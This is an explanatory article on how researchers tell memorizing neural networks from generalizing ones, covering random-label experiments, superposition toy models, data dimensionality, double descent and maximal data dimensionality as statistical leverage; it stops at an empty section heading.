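# Geometric signatures that distinguish memorizing neural networks from generalizing ones

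## What memorizing, generalizing and a geometric signature are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in a set of examples. Different settings of the weights can fit the same examples. A memorizing solution fits them using information specific to each one, as a lookup table does. A generalizing solution uses structure that also holds outside the set, as a formula does. A geometric signature is a quantity that researchers propose for telling the two apart, based on the size of the weights, the arrangement of the network's internal activity, or the curvature of the loss.

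Researchers usually tell memorizing networks from generalizing ones by testing them on new examples. With CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, a researcher trains a classifier on some of the photographs and holds back the rest. The training error is the share of training photographs the classifier gets wrong, and the test error is the share of held-back photographs it gets wrong. Test error estimates the true risk, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as the probability that the classifier mislabels a randomly drawn example. The generalization gap is the difference between true risk and training error. A classifier that gets every training photograph right and 14% of the held-back ones wrong has a gap of about 14 percentage points. However, measuring test error requires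 clean held-back data, and the result describes the network as a whole, without showing which examples the network stored or in which layer.

### The random-label experiment

Training error alone cannot distinguish a memorizing solution from a generalizing one. In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then again on a copy in which every photograph had a random label. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random label, so a network can fit that copy only by memorizing each photograph's label.

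| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Blind guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The architecture and training settings were the same for both sets of labels, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, a bigger version of Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise.

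The true-label network and the random-label network have the same number of weights and the same capacity to fit arbitrary labels. These properties, and any others that are equal for both networks, cannot explain why only one of them generalizes or serve as a signature.

Random labels have since become the usual way to produce a memorizing network on purpose, but some layers of such a network may still hold general information about images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 photographs and then on new ones. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had picked up properties of the photographs. In other cases it hurt, because the later layers had specialized.

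### Three meanings of "memorization"

"Memorization" can describe a whole model that fits its training set but fails on new data, as a network trained on random labels does. Researchers also use the word for how a model handles a single example and for the recall of text. A signature that detects one kind of memorization may well miss the others.

For a single example, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a leave-one-out score:

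mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training with it) − P(correct on example i after training without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. A typical photograph of a truck scores near 0, because a network can learn to classify it from the other trucks. A truck labeled "cat" can score near 1. Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared the networks trained on a given photograph with those that were not. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. Such memorization therefore helps a model generalize. Some of the high-scoring photographs are mislabeled, but others are rare cases, and similar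 ones appear in the test set.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts a language model's output as verbatim recall only if it matches the source almost word for word and the match is long enough that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation. Recall varies greatly between texts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the Llama 2 models reproduced much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, and larger models generally reproduced more than smaller ones.

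Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can produce a text without having stored it. For example, a model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power 100 may have seen the answer or calculated it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to count a match as memorization only when its probability exceeds a threshold set on text from outside the training data. Morris and colleagues instead measure "unintended memorization" in bits, defined as the information a model holds about a particular text beyond what a good general model of such texts would supply. On random bitstrings, which have no general patterns to learn, GPT-family models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

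### One network can do both

Memorizing and generalizing are two ends of a range. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily as the fraction grew. They had learned the pattern that remained and memorized the exceptions.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found that different neurons in one small network handled memorizing and generalizing. The network learned modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock) from a training set in which 35% of the answers were wrong. Its accuracy came close to 100% both on the training set, wrong answers included, and on test sums with correct answers. When the researchers removed one group of neurons, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but kept its test accuracy.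 Removing neurons from the other group lowered test accuracy, and the network still gave the memorized wrong answers.

The balance between memorizing and generalizing can also shift during training. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes language models shifting smoothly from representations based on general structure to ones based on memorized material. In such cases, a signature should not simply classify the whole network as memorizing or generalizing.

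### Hidden vectors, features and superposition

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers an input produces at a given layer are called activations, and the list of them is the input's hidden vector at that layer. In a layer of 512 units, a photograph becomes a point in 512-dimensional space, and a training set becomes a cloud of such points.

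A feature is a property that recurs across inputs and that a network may represent as a direction in this space. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that one direction represents gender and another represents royalty.

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Networks can use these extra directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions.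 When every feature was active often, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, so that two were rarely active together, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) shows in a similar toy model that individual training examples can take up directions in the same way, which gives memorization a possible geometric form.

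### Weight decay, double descent and grokking

Much of the evidence about signatures comes from training runs in which a network switches between memorizing and generalizing. These runs often use weight decay, which pushes the network toward small weights and therefore a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). With enough weight decay, the networks of Doshi and colleagues stopped memorizing the wrong answers in their training data, and training accuracy settled near 65% while test accuracy reached 100%. The effect on ordinary image classifiers can be slight. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%.

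Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed it along several axes:

- Model size: on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomized, widening a standard image classifier first lowered test error, then raised it, then lowered it again.
- Training time: with 20% of the labels randomized, the test error of one large classifier went through the same fall, rise and fall as training continued.
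- Amount of data: some German-to-English translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, where training can only just fit all the examples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at this point there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and that forcing it to fit a few wrong labels destroys its overall structure. A larger network has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new examples.

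Double descent also occurs in linear models. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows the effect of added data in linear regression, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that a linear model and a deep network follow the same curve as their size increases. Double descent is uncommon in current practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it usually disappears when researchers stop training early, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

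Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who introduced the term in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Training accuracy stayed flat for most of the run while the network's solution changed, so grokking is a natural test for geometric signatures.

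In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published discussion between the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry uses "grokking" for any sudden rise in test performance, including one that comes before the network has fitted its training set. Here the word has a narrower sense, in which the rise comes only after a delay, once the network has fitted its training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers generalized on modular division without this delay, even when they had room to store the whole training set, while larger ones memorized first. Larger networks fit random labels faster, and the delay appears at about the size where memorizing becomes faster than finding the rule.

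### Geometric signatures and what to ask of them

Memorizing and generalizing networks plausibly differ in their geometry because a rule uses the same weights for many examples, whereas storage, in Kaarel's argument, uses separate weights for each one. Memorizing should then leave traces such as larger weights, or directions that serve a single example. Researchers have proposed many measures based on similar ideas. For example, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "geometric signature" for the logarithm of the ratio of a network's effective dimension at its output to that at its input. Effective dimension counts the directions that carry most of the variation in a set of vectors.

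How much such a measure is worth depends on four questions.

1. Does it separate the two solutions in controlled cases, where the experimenter knows which is which? Random labels and deliberately wrong answers provide such cases. Experiment has to carry the weight here, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, no theorem links properties of an individual model such as a low norm to good generalization. Intuition is a poor guide as well: *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that memorized facts can settle into an orderly arrangement, so tidy geometry does not by itself show that a network has found a rule.

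2. Does it depend on the function the network computes, or only on how the weights happen to express that function? Elhage and colleagues describe a simple case. Multiply all word embeddings by an invertible matrix *M*, and multiply the weights that read them by the inverse of *M*. Every output stays the same. Yet if *M* stretches one axis a hundredfold, the angles between the vectors change, and so can their effective dimension and the weight norm. A measure that moves under this operation can still be informative, but only if training reliably favors one way of writing the function over the others.

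3. Can one compute it without knowing the answer in advance? Doshi and colleagues sorted their neurons by how closely the weights followed a periodic wave, which worked because mathematicians can write down the periodic solution to modular addition. Nobody has such a formula for recognizing cats. A more portable example comes from image generators. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how strongly a generator pulls nearby images toward a given image, and the comparison needs only the model, its own output and some held-out pictures.

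4. Does it hold at every layer and training step? In that image generator, training and held-out pictures gave the same reading until step 65,000, well after the model had begun to overfit at about step 45,000, though still ahead of the first copied picture at step 90,000. Location matters too. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network to save computing time, their score failed completely to find the memorized examples, evidence that most of the memorization sat in the deeper representation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which looks for memorization in the directions of weight space to which the outputs are most and least sensitive, adds a further complication: the separation was much cleaner when the researchers computed it on a denoised dataset than on the full training data.

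## Polygons of features and polygons of training examples

Henighan and colleagues found a clear geometric difference between memorizing and generalizing in a small network. The network compresses a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, into a hidden vector of two numbers, which can be plotted as a point. It then rebuilds the list as well as it can. When the network trains on a few examples, their hidden vectors form a regular polygon with one corner per example. With many thousands of examples, that polygon disappears and five of the features form a pentagon instead.

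### The toy model

Each input is a list of 10,000 entries, and each entry is the value of one feature. An entry is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues then rescale every input to length 1. The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has two rows and 10,000 columns. Column i, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the two-dimensional hidden space. To rebuild feature i, the network takes the dot product of wᵢ with the hidden vector h, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. The dot product is large when wᵢ and h point the same way.

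The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, summed over all entries and averaged over the training examples. Every input has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1, a useful baseline for the numbers below.

The network uses the same matrix W to compress and to reconstruct, so rotations and reflections are the only changes of axes guaranteed to leave its outputs unchanged. Both preserve all lengths and angles.

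Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied almost the same network with unlimited new inputs, so it had nothing to memorize. Henighan and colleagues instead fixed a training set of T examples and varied T. They chose the setup to make memorization as visible as possible. With so many features and so few active at once, two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so most pairs of examples are at right angles.

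### Why features form polygons

The simplest case of superposition is two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the hidden vector is 0.8. The first output is then 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8), which is zero, so the network reconstructs both features perfectly. If both features have the value 0.8, they cancel and the network recovers neither. The arrangement therefore works well when the features are rarely active together. It also depends on the ReLU. As features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained, according to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

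In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces a positive signal for its two neighbors. A negative bias reduces this interference, and longer feature vectors make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best values for inputs with exactly one active feature: a length of 1.17 for each vector and −0.28 for each bias. A feature of size 1 then comes out as 1.09, each neighbor comes out as 0.14, and any feature smaller than about 0.2 comes out as 0. These values are a compromise, because the same bias has to work for both large and small features.

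With more hidden dimensions, features form other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of the space with a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each of two opposite features scores 1/2, and a feature the network does not represent scores 0. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how charged particles that repel one another settle on a sphere.

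*Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains the regularity through tight frames, which are sets of vectors that cover every direction of a space equally. A regular polygon is one example. In this analysis, features use nearly all the capacity, and tight frames are stable end points of training.

The network of Henighan and colleagues learns only about five features out of 10,000. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that a network leaves some features out entirely when its hidden layer is too narrow, even if all features are equally common. The width needed to give every feature a direction grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For n = 10,000 and E = 10, that is about 70 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The theory assumes wide layers, so it does not predict the number five, but it shows that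 two dimensions are far too few.

The number of features a layer can hold also depends on the loss. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, scored a network only on how well it rebuilt one target feature, ignoring false signals elsewhere. With this easier task, a two-dimensional layer held dozens of features without any ReLU. A polygon with many corners is therefore not always a sign of memorization, and one has to check whether the corners represent features or training examples.

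### Measuring the share of each training example

When Henighan and colleagues trained the model on small datasets, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed regular polygons. They conclude that overfitting in this model means storing data points instead of features in superposition.

To compare the two arrangements, they applied the dimensionality formula to training examples. The data dimensionality of example i, with hidden vector hᵢ = Wxᵢ, is

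D(i) = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

For a regular polygon with T corners at distance r from the center, the numerator is r². The denominator is r² times the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between example i and every example, including itself. That sum is T/2 for three or more evenly spaced points. The ratio is therefore 2/T, or m/T with m = 2 hidden dimensions, so five examples get 2/5 of a dimension each and 30 get 1/15 each.

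In small datasets, the measured dimensionality of training examples followed m/T, while that of every feature stayed low. In large datasets, five features had clearly higher dimensionality, and almost everything else was close to zero. The values for these five were noticeably below the 2/5 expected of a pentagon. Henighan and colleagues believe this is because the other 9,995 features, though individually tiny, together add substantially to the denominator.

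In the toy model, the evidence for memorization is that every example has the same data dimensionality, m/T. An average of m/T is not enough, because any set of hidden vectors that covers all directions equally has that average, whatever the network has learned. In a network that has learned five features, the dimensionalities are very unequal, because about 99.5% of examples contain none of the five and have hidden vectors near zero.

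The measure has done poorly in more ordinary networks. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) adapted it to networks with several layers and trained them on a synthetic task with either true or shuffled answers. Data dimensionality did not distinguish networks trained on true answers from those trained on shuffled ones. Feature dimensionality differed somewhat in the first layer, but its distribution changed substantially when the researchers merely rescaled the network's output. Henighan and colleagues switched to a modified version, maximal data dimensionality (D*), for a network trained on images of digits.

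### How a polygon stores examples exactly

A short derivation shows how two hidden dimensions can hold more than two examples without error, and what tradeoff this involves. Suppose the T training examples all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Because their entries are never negative, two examples can be orthogonal only if they share no active features, so each feature is active in at most one example.

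1. Place the hidden vectors h₁, …, h_T at equal angles on a circle of radius r, and set W = Σⱼ hⱼxⱼᵀ. Because the examples are at right angles, Wxᵢ = hᵢ, so each example lands on its own corner.
2. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives Σⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ) xⱼ, which is a mixture of all the examples. The correct example has weight r², and an example at angle θ from it has weight r² cos θ.
3. Set the bias to b = −c Σⱼ xⱼ. Since no two examples share a feature, this subtracts the same number c from the weight of every example. The ReLU then removes every example whose weight has become negative.
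4. The output is correct if the right example ends with weight 1 and its nearest neighbors end at zero or below. This requires r² − c = 1 and r² cos(2π/T) ≤ c.

Combining the two conditions gives the smallest radius that works:

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

For T = 5, the squared radius is 1.45. Before the bias is added, the correct example has weight 1.45, its two neighbors have 0.45 and the other two have −1.17. The bias subtracts 0.45, which leaves 1 for the correct example, and after the ReLU the other four are zero. For T = 30, the neighbors are only 12 degrees away, and the squared radius has to be about 46. The correct example has weight 45.8 and its neighbors have 44.8. This difference must always be 1, so the radius has to grow as the angle between neighbors shrinks.

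| Examples (T) | Angle between neighbors | Squared radius | Norm of W | Data dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 72° | 1.45 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 36° | 5.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 12° | 46 | 37 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 225 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 50,661 | 7,118 | 0.002 |

The squared radius grows roughly as T²/20. The norm of W is the radius times the square root of T, so it grows as T to the power 1.5. Storing more examples therefore requires larger weights in this model. Henighan and colleagues note that the network could memorize any number of such examples with unlimited numerical precision.

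Rescaling the inputs matters here because it gives every training example length 1, so one bias can be exactly right for all of them. A feature in the pentagon can take any value between 0 and 1, and no single bias suits all of those values. The rescaling is unnecessary if the network is allowed to use different weights to compress and to rebuild the input. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) shows that whole training images can also be stored in the columns of a denoising autoencoder's weight matrix.

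### What happens as the training set grows

In the original experiments, the polygon of examples began to lose its regular shape at about 700 examples, and the pentagon of features appeared at about 5,000. Between these sizes, Henighan and colleagues could not tell what the network was doing. The lengths of the hidden vectors and the norm of W rose at first, as the derivation predicts, but peaked at about T = 30, although the exact solution requires them to keep growing. They then fell quickly in the middle range and leveled off once the network had learned features.

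Test loss had a bump in the same middle range, even when averaged over four training sets of each size, which is double descent in the amount of data. The data contained no wrong labels, since the target was the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the effect to the compression, because two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features without some error.

The bump in test loss is small, rising to about 1.01, compared with 1 for a network that outputs only zeros. The gain from generalizing is even smaller. Each feature accounts on average for one ten-thousandth of an input's squared length, so a network that rebuilt five features perfectly would have a loss of 0.9995. The toy model shows a change in what the network stores much more clearly than it shows a useful gain in accuracy.

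The bump also appears with more than two hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied both T and m and found regions where more data or a wider layer increased the test loss. With four hidden dimensions, less weight decay made the bump larger, and a weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times their usual setting, removed it. Longer training also made the bump larger.

Two researchers repeated the work and reported their results in comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, saw the same sequence of shapes but at different dataset sizes.

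| Result with two hidden dimensions | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular polygon of examples breaks down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Network learns general features | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

A loss of 5,000 means that the outputs were typically about 70 times as long as the inputs. Jermyn's biases also peaked at about three times the size of the original ones. Neither side could find the cause, although Henighan and colleagues suspected an unnoticed difference in the training settings. Jermyn's networks do closely match the derivation in one respect. The norm of the biases started below the norm of the weights and overtook it as the dataset grew, which happens at seven examples in the exact solution.

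Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, and found similar shapes and a similar bump. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. With these settings, the bump appeared at datasets one-tenth the size.

### When the network learns features

Jermyn tested two explanations for the dataset size at which features appear. One was that weight decay penalizes a large polygon of examples too heavily. If so, stronger weight decay should make features appear with smaller datasets. Jermyn varied the weight decay, but the transition stayed at the same dataset size.

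The other explanation was that the network must train on each feature several times, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the features that accompany it. This explanation fitted the results much better. Jermyn varied how often features were active, and networks with very different settings all learned the features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. The rule also accounts for Hobbhahn's earlier bump, since features active ten times as often reach that count with a tenth of the examples. The agreement was weaker in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn suspected that other factors were involved.

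### Repeated examples

Jermyn also trained networks on datasets in which some examples were repeated. With 30,000 examples in total, two or three copies of an example made little difference. When one example occurred five times, the network stored it in place of one of the five features, so it held four features and one example side by side. When more than five examples had enough copies, the network stored five of them and no features.

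A rough calculation gives the number of copies at which this happens. Suppose there are N features, each active with probability p and with a typical value A. A feature appears in about Tp of the T examples, so learning it lowers the total loss by about TpA. An example has about Np active features, so memorizing one that occurs R times lowers the loss by about RNpA. Memorizing therefore lowers the loss more when R is greater than T/N. Because p cancels out, this threshold should not depend on how sparse the features are.

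For larger values of T/N, the experiments followed this rule with a constant of about 0.4, so with a million examples and 10,000 features, an example would need about 40 copies. For smaller values, the networks needed more than T/N copies, which fits the result for 30,000 examples, where T/N is 3. The data were noisy, and Jermyn counted an example as memorized if its data dimensionality was in the top 0.1%, which he considered only a rough proxy.

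Language models show a similar competition. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on text of which 90% was unique and 10% consisted of a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million weights, which then performed almost as badly as one with 340 million. Far fewer or far more repetitions did less damage. The harm was greatest when the model had just become able to memorize the repeated text. Repetition especially damaged the ability to copy a passage from earlier in the input, which is a general skill. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing uses up a large part of the model's capacity. In Jermyn's network, such displacement can be seen directly, because a stored example takes the place of a feature.

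### The July 2023 correction

Six months after the original paper, Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan returned to the confusing middle range in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of informal research notes. They trained networks with a variety of learning rates, compared the training losses, and found that the middle range was a product of failed optimization. The memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, but the original training runs had not found it.

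Elhage and colleagues had already warned that networks with two hidden dimensions are surprisingly hard to train, and they got clean results only by fitting each network several times and keeping the best. In some of Henighan and colleagues' small-data runs, the examples settled on two circles of different sizes that never merged. Jermyn also saw networks trained on 10,000 examples learn general features and then lose them, as one would expect if memorizing still gave a lower training loss.

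The size of the required weights probably contributed. AdamW, the training algorithm in the original experiments, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so a weight can move about 25 in total over the full 50,000 steps. An exact polygon of 30 examples needs biases of about 12 on average, which AdamW can reach in that time, but a polygon of 100 examples needs biases of well over 100. This would explain why the weights stopped growing at about T = 30, and why different learning rates gave different results.

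A similar estimate shows how memorizing can remain the better fit for so long. A pentagon of five perfectly reconstructed features lowers the loss by at most 0.0005. A network that stores K of its T training examples exactly and outputs zeros for the others lowers the training loss by K/T. With 500,000 examples, it needs to store only 250 to match the pentagon, and a polygon can hold that many if the examples' active features do not overlap.

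At about 500,000 examples, the curves for the two solutions cross, and the solution with the lowest training loss switches abruptly from the memorizing one to the generalizing one. Anthropic describes this as a first-order phase transition, like the melting of ice.

The memorizing solution also changes with the amount of data. The network can store up to about 1,000 examples individually. Beyond that, too many examples share features for exact storage to work, so the network stores clusters of related examples. In plots, the examples in these solutions form small triangles. Clusters make the two kinds of polygon harder to tell apart, because a cluster direction serves many examples, as a feature does, but still depends on which examples were in the training set. A signature based only on directions that belong to a single example would miss this kind of memorization.

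### What the correction means for double descent

In the original account, the network stores examples while they are few, learns features once there is enough data, and does badly in between. The correction keeps this explanation for small datasets but changes it for larger ones. Between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples, a memorizing solution fitted the training data better, but the original networks learned general features because training failed to find that solution. Jermyn's figure of ten appearances per feature therefore describes when this training procedure learns features. Features don't give the lowest training loss until each one has appeared about 500 times.

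The position and height of the bump then depend on how training went, which could explain why Jermyn's numbers differed so much from the original ones. The bump is still a real property of the trained networks, and it also appeared with more than three hidden dimensions, where training was much more reliable. Better optimization might well move the bump to larger datasets without removing it, since there is no particular reason to expect a network that stores clusters to do well on new inputs. Longer training also made the bump larger, which supports this. Anthropic expects failures of this kind to be much less common in realistic networks, which have far more hidden dimensions.

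### Phase transitions in related models

Chen and colleagues analyzed a version of the toy model in which each input has exactly one active feature. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction. Training often slows near such points. They conjecture that among polygons with more than eight corners that use every feature, only those with a multiple of four corners are critical points. Polygons of examples have no such restriction, since the derivation above works for any number of corners.

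They also compared two ways of choosing a solution. In Bayesian statistics, the data assign a probability to every setting of the weights, and the most probable region is roughly the one with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of samples, L is the loss and λ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. More data gives more importance to a low loss. With six features and two hidden dimensions, a pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a complexity of 7, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a complexity of 8.5. The theory predicted that the hexagon would take over at about 600 samples, and sampling from the Bayesian distribution showed the change between 600 and 700. In ordinary training, Chen and colleagues never saw a network change from a pentagon to a hexagon.

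The July 2023 correction exposed the same gap between the solution the data favor and the one training reaches. However, the analysis does not cover memorization. When every input contains a single feature, all examples of that feature lie in the same direction, so the network cannot form a separate polygon of examples.

Hopfield networks offer a closer parallel to the change from examples to features. A Hopfield network consists of units that are each +1 or −1, and it stores patterns in the connections between them. A stored pattern is an attractor, meaning that the network returns to it after some of its units are flipped. For unrelated random patterns, storage works up to about 0.138 patterns per unit and then collapses. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses patterns built by mixing a limited set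 of shared features.

When the network stored few patterns, those patterns were attractors. With more patterns, storage failed, and the attractors resembled neither patterns nor features. With even more, the features became attractors, although nobody had given them to the network directly. This happened only if there were fewer than about 0.138 features per unit. The features become attractors because the connections are a sum over all the patterns. As patterns accumulate, their individual details average out, and the connections approach those of a network that had stored the features themselves.

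Failed optimization can't explain the confused middle range in this model, because a fixed formula sets the connections. The model therefore shows that a gap between storing examples and learning features is possible, but not that trained networks must have one.

*Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) shows that, with enough data, the same model begins to combine the features it has learned, and the training patterns become attractors again. Unseen patterns also become attractors if they are mixtures of the same features. A training example can therefore be an attractor either because the network stored it or because the network learned the underlying structure, and the only way to tell which is to check whether unseen examples are attractors too.

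## How much of a layer one training example occupies

Data dimensionality works in the toy model because the training examples barely overlap, but examples in ordinary datasets overlap a great deal. A network that has memorized an odd handwritten 7 probably still detects strokes which that 7 shares with thousands of others. The 7's hidden vector then points partly along shared directions and partly along a direction of its own, and the shared part lowers the example's data dimensionality.

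Chris Olah proposed a remedy in a comment that accompanies the paper by Henighan and colleagues. Maximal data dimensionality, written D*, is

D*(i) = sup_v (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, v is any direction, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. For a fixed v, the ratio is the example's share of all the activity along v. "Sup" (supremum) means that D* is the largest value this ratio can reach as v varies, whereas the original data dimensionality fixes v at the direction of hᵢ.

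Suppose nine examples have the hidden vector (1, 0) and a tenth has a vector that varies:

| Hidden vector of the tenth example | Its data dimensionality | Its D* | D* of each of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| (1, 1) | 0.31 | 1 | 1/9 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0.10 | 1 | 1/9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two measures agree on the tenth example when its vector is at right angles to the rest. When its vector is (1, 1), the example also activates the shared feature, and its data dimensionality drops to 0.31. D* stays at 1 because the other nine examples have no activity along the vertical axis. D* is also 1 in the row for (1, 0.01), which is a weakness of the measure, because the rest of the network may not use a private component as small as 0.01.

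### D* is statistical leverage

The formula for D* uses the pseudoinverse of M = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, a square matrix with one row per hidden dimension. The pseudoinverse, M⁺, acts as an ordinary inverse on the directions the hidden vectors occupy and is zero on directions orthogonal to those.

1. The denominator of the ratio equals vᵀMv.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (v · hᵢ)² ≤ (vᵀMv)(hᵢᵀM⁺hᵢ), so the ratio can never exceed hᵢᵀM⁺hᵢ.
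3. Choosing v = M⁺hᵢ makes the two sides equal.

Therefore

D*(i) = hᵢᵀ M⁺ hᵢ

Statisticians call this quantity the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when no combination of the other hidden vectors produces hᵢ. The leverages of all the examples add up to the trace of M⁺M, which equals the rank of the hidden vectors, the number of independent directions they span. In the first row of the table, the sum is 9 × 1/9 + 1 = 2.

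In a layer with 512 dimensions, the D* scores of all examples therefore add up to at most 512, however much the network has memorized. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, every example can score 1, and the measure carries no information.

Multiplying all the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix also leaves D* unchanged, so D* does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike angles or the weight norm. This invariance causes the weakness in the table, since stretching the vertical axis a hundredfold turns (1, 0.01) into (1, 1) without changing D*.

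Olah noted that D* is closely linked to the likelihood of each example under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the activations. For a Gaussian centered at zero, D* times the number of examples equals the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A high D* therefore means by definition that an example's hidden vector is unusual, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also means that the network has memorized the example.

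### The handwritten digits

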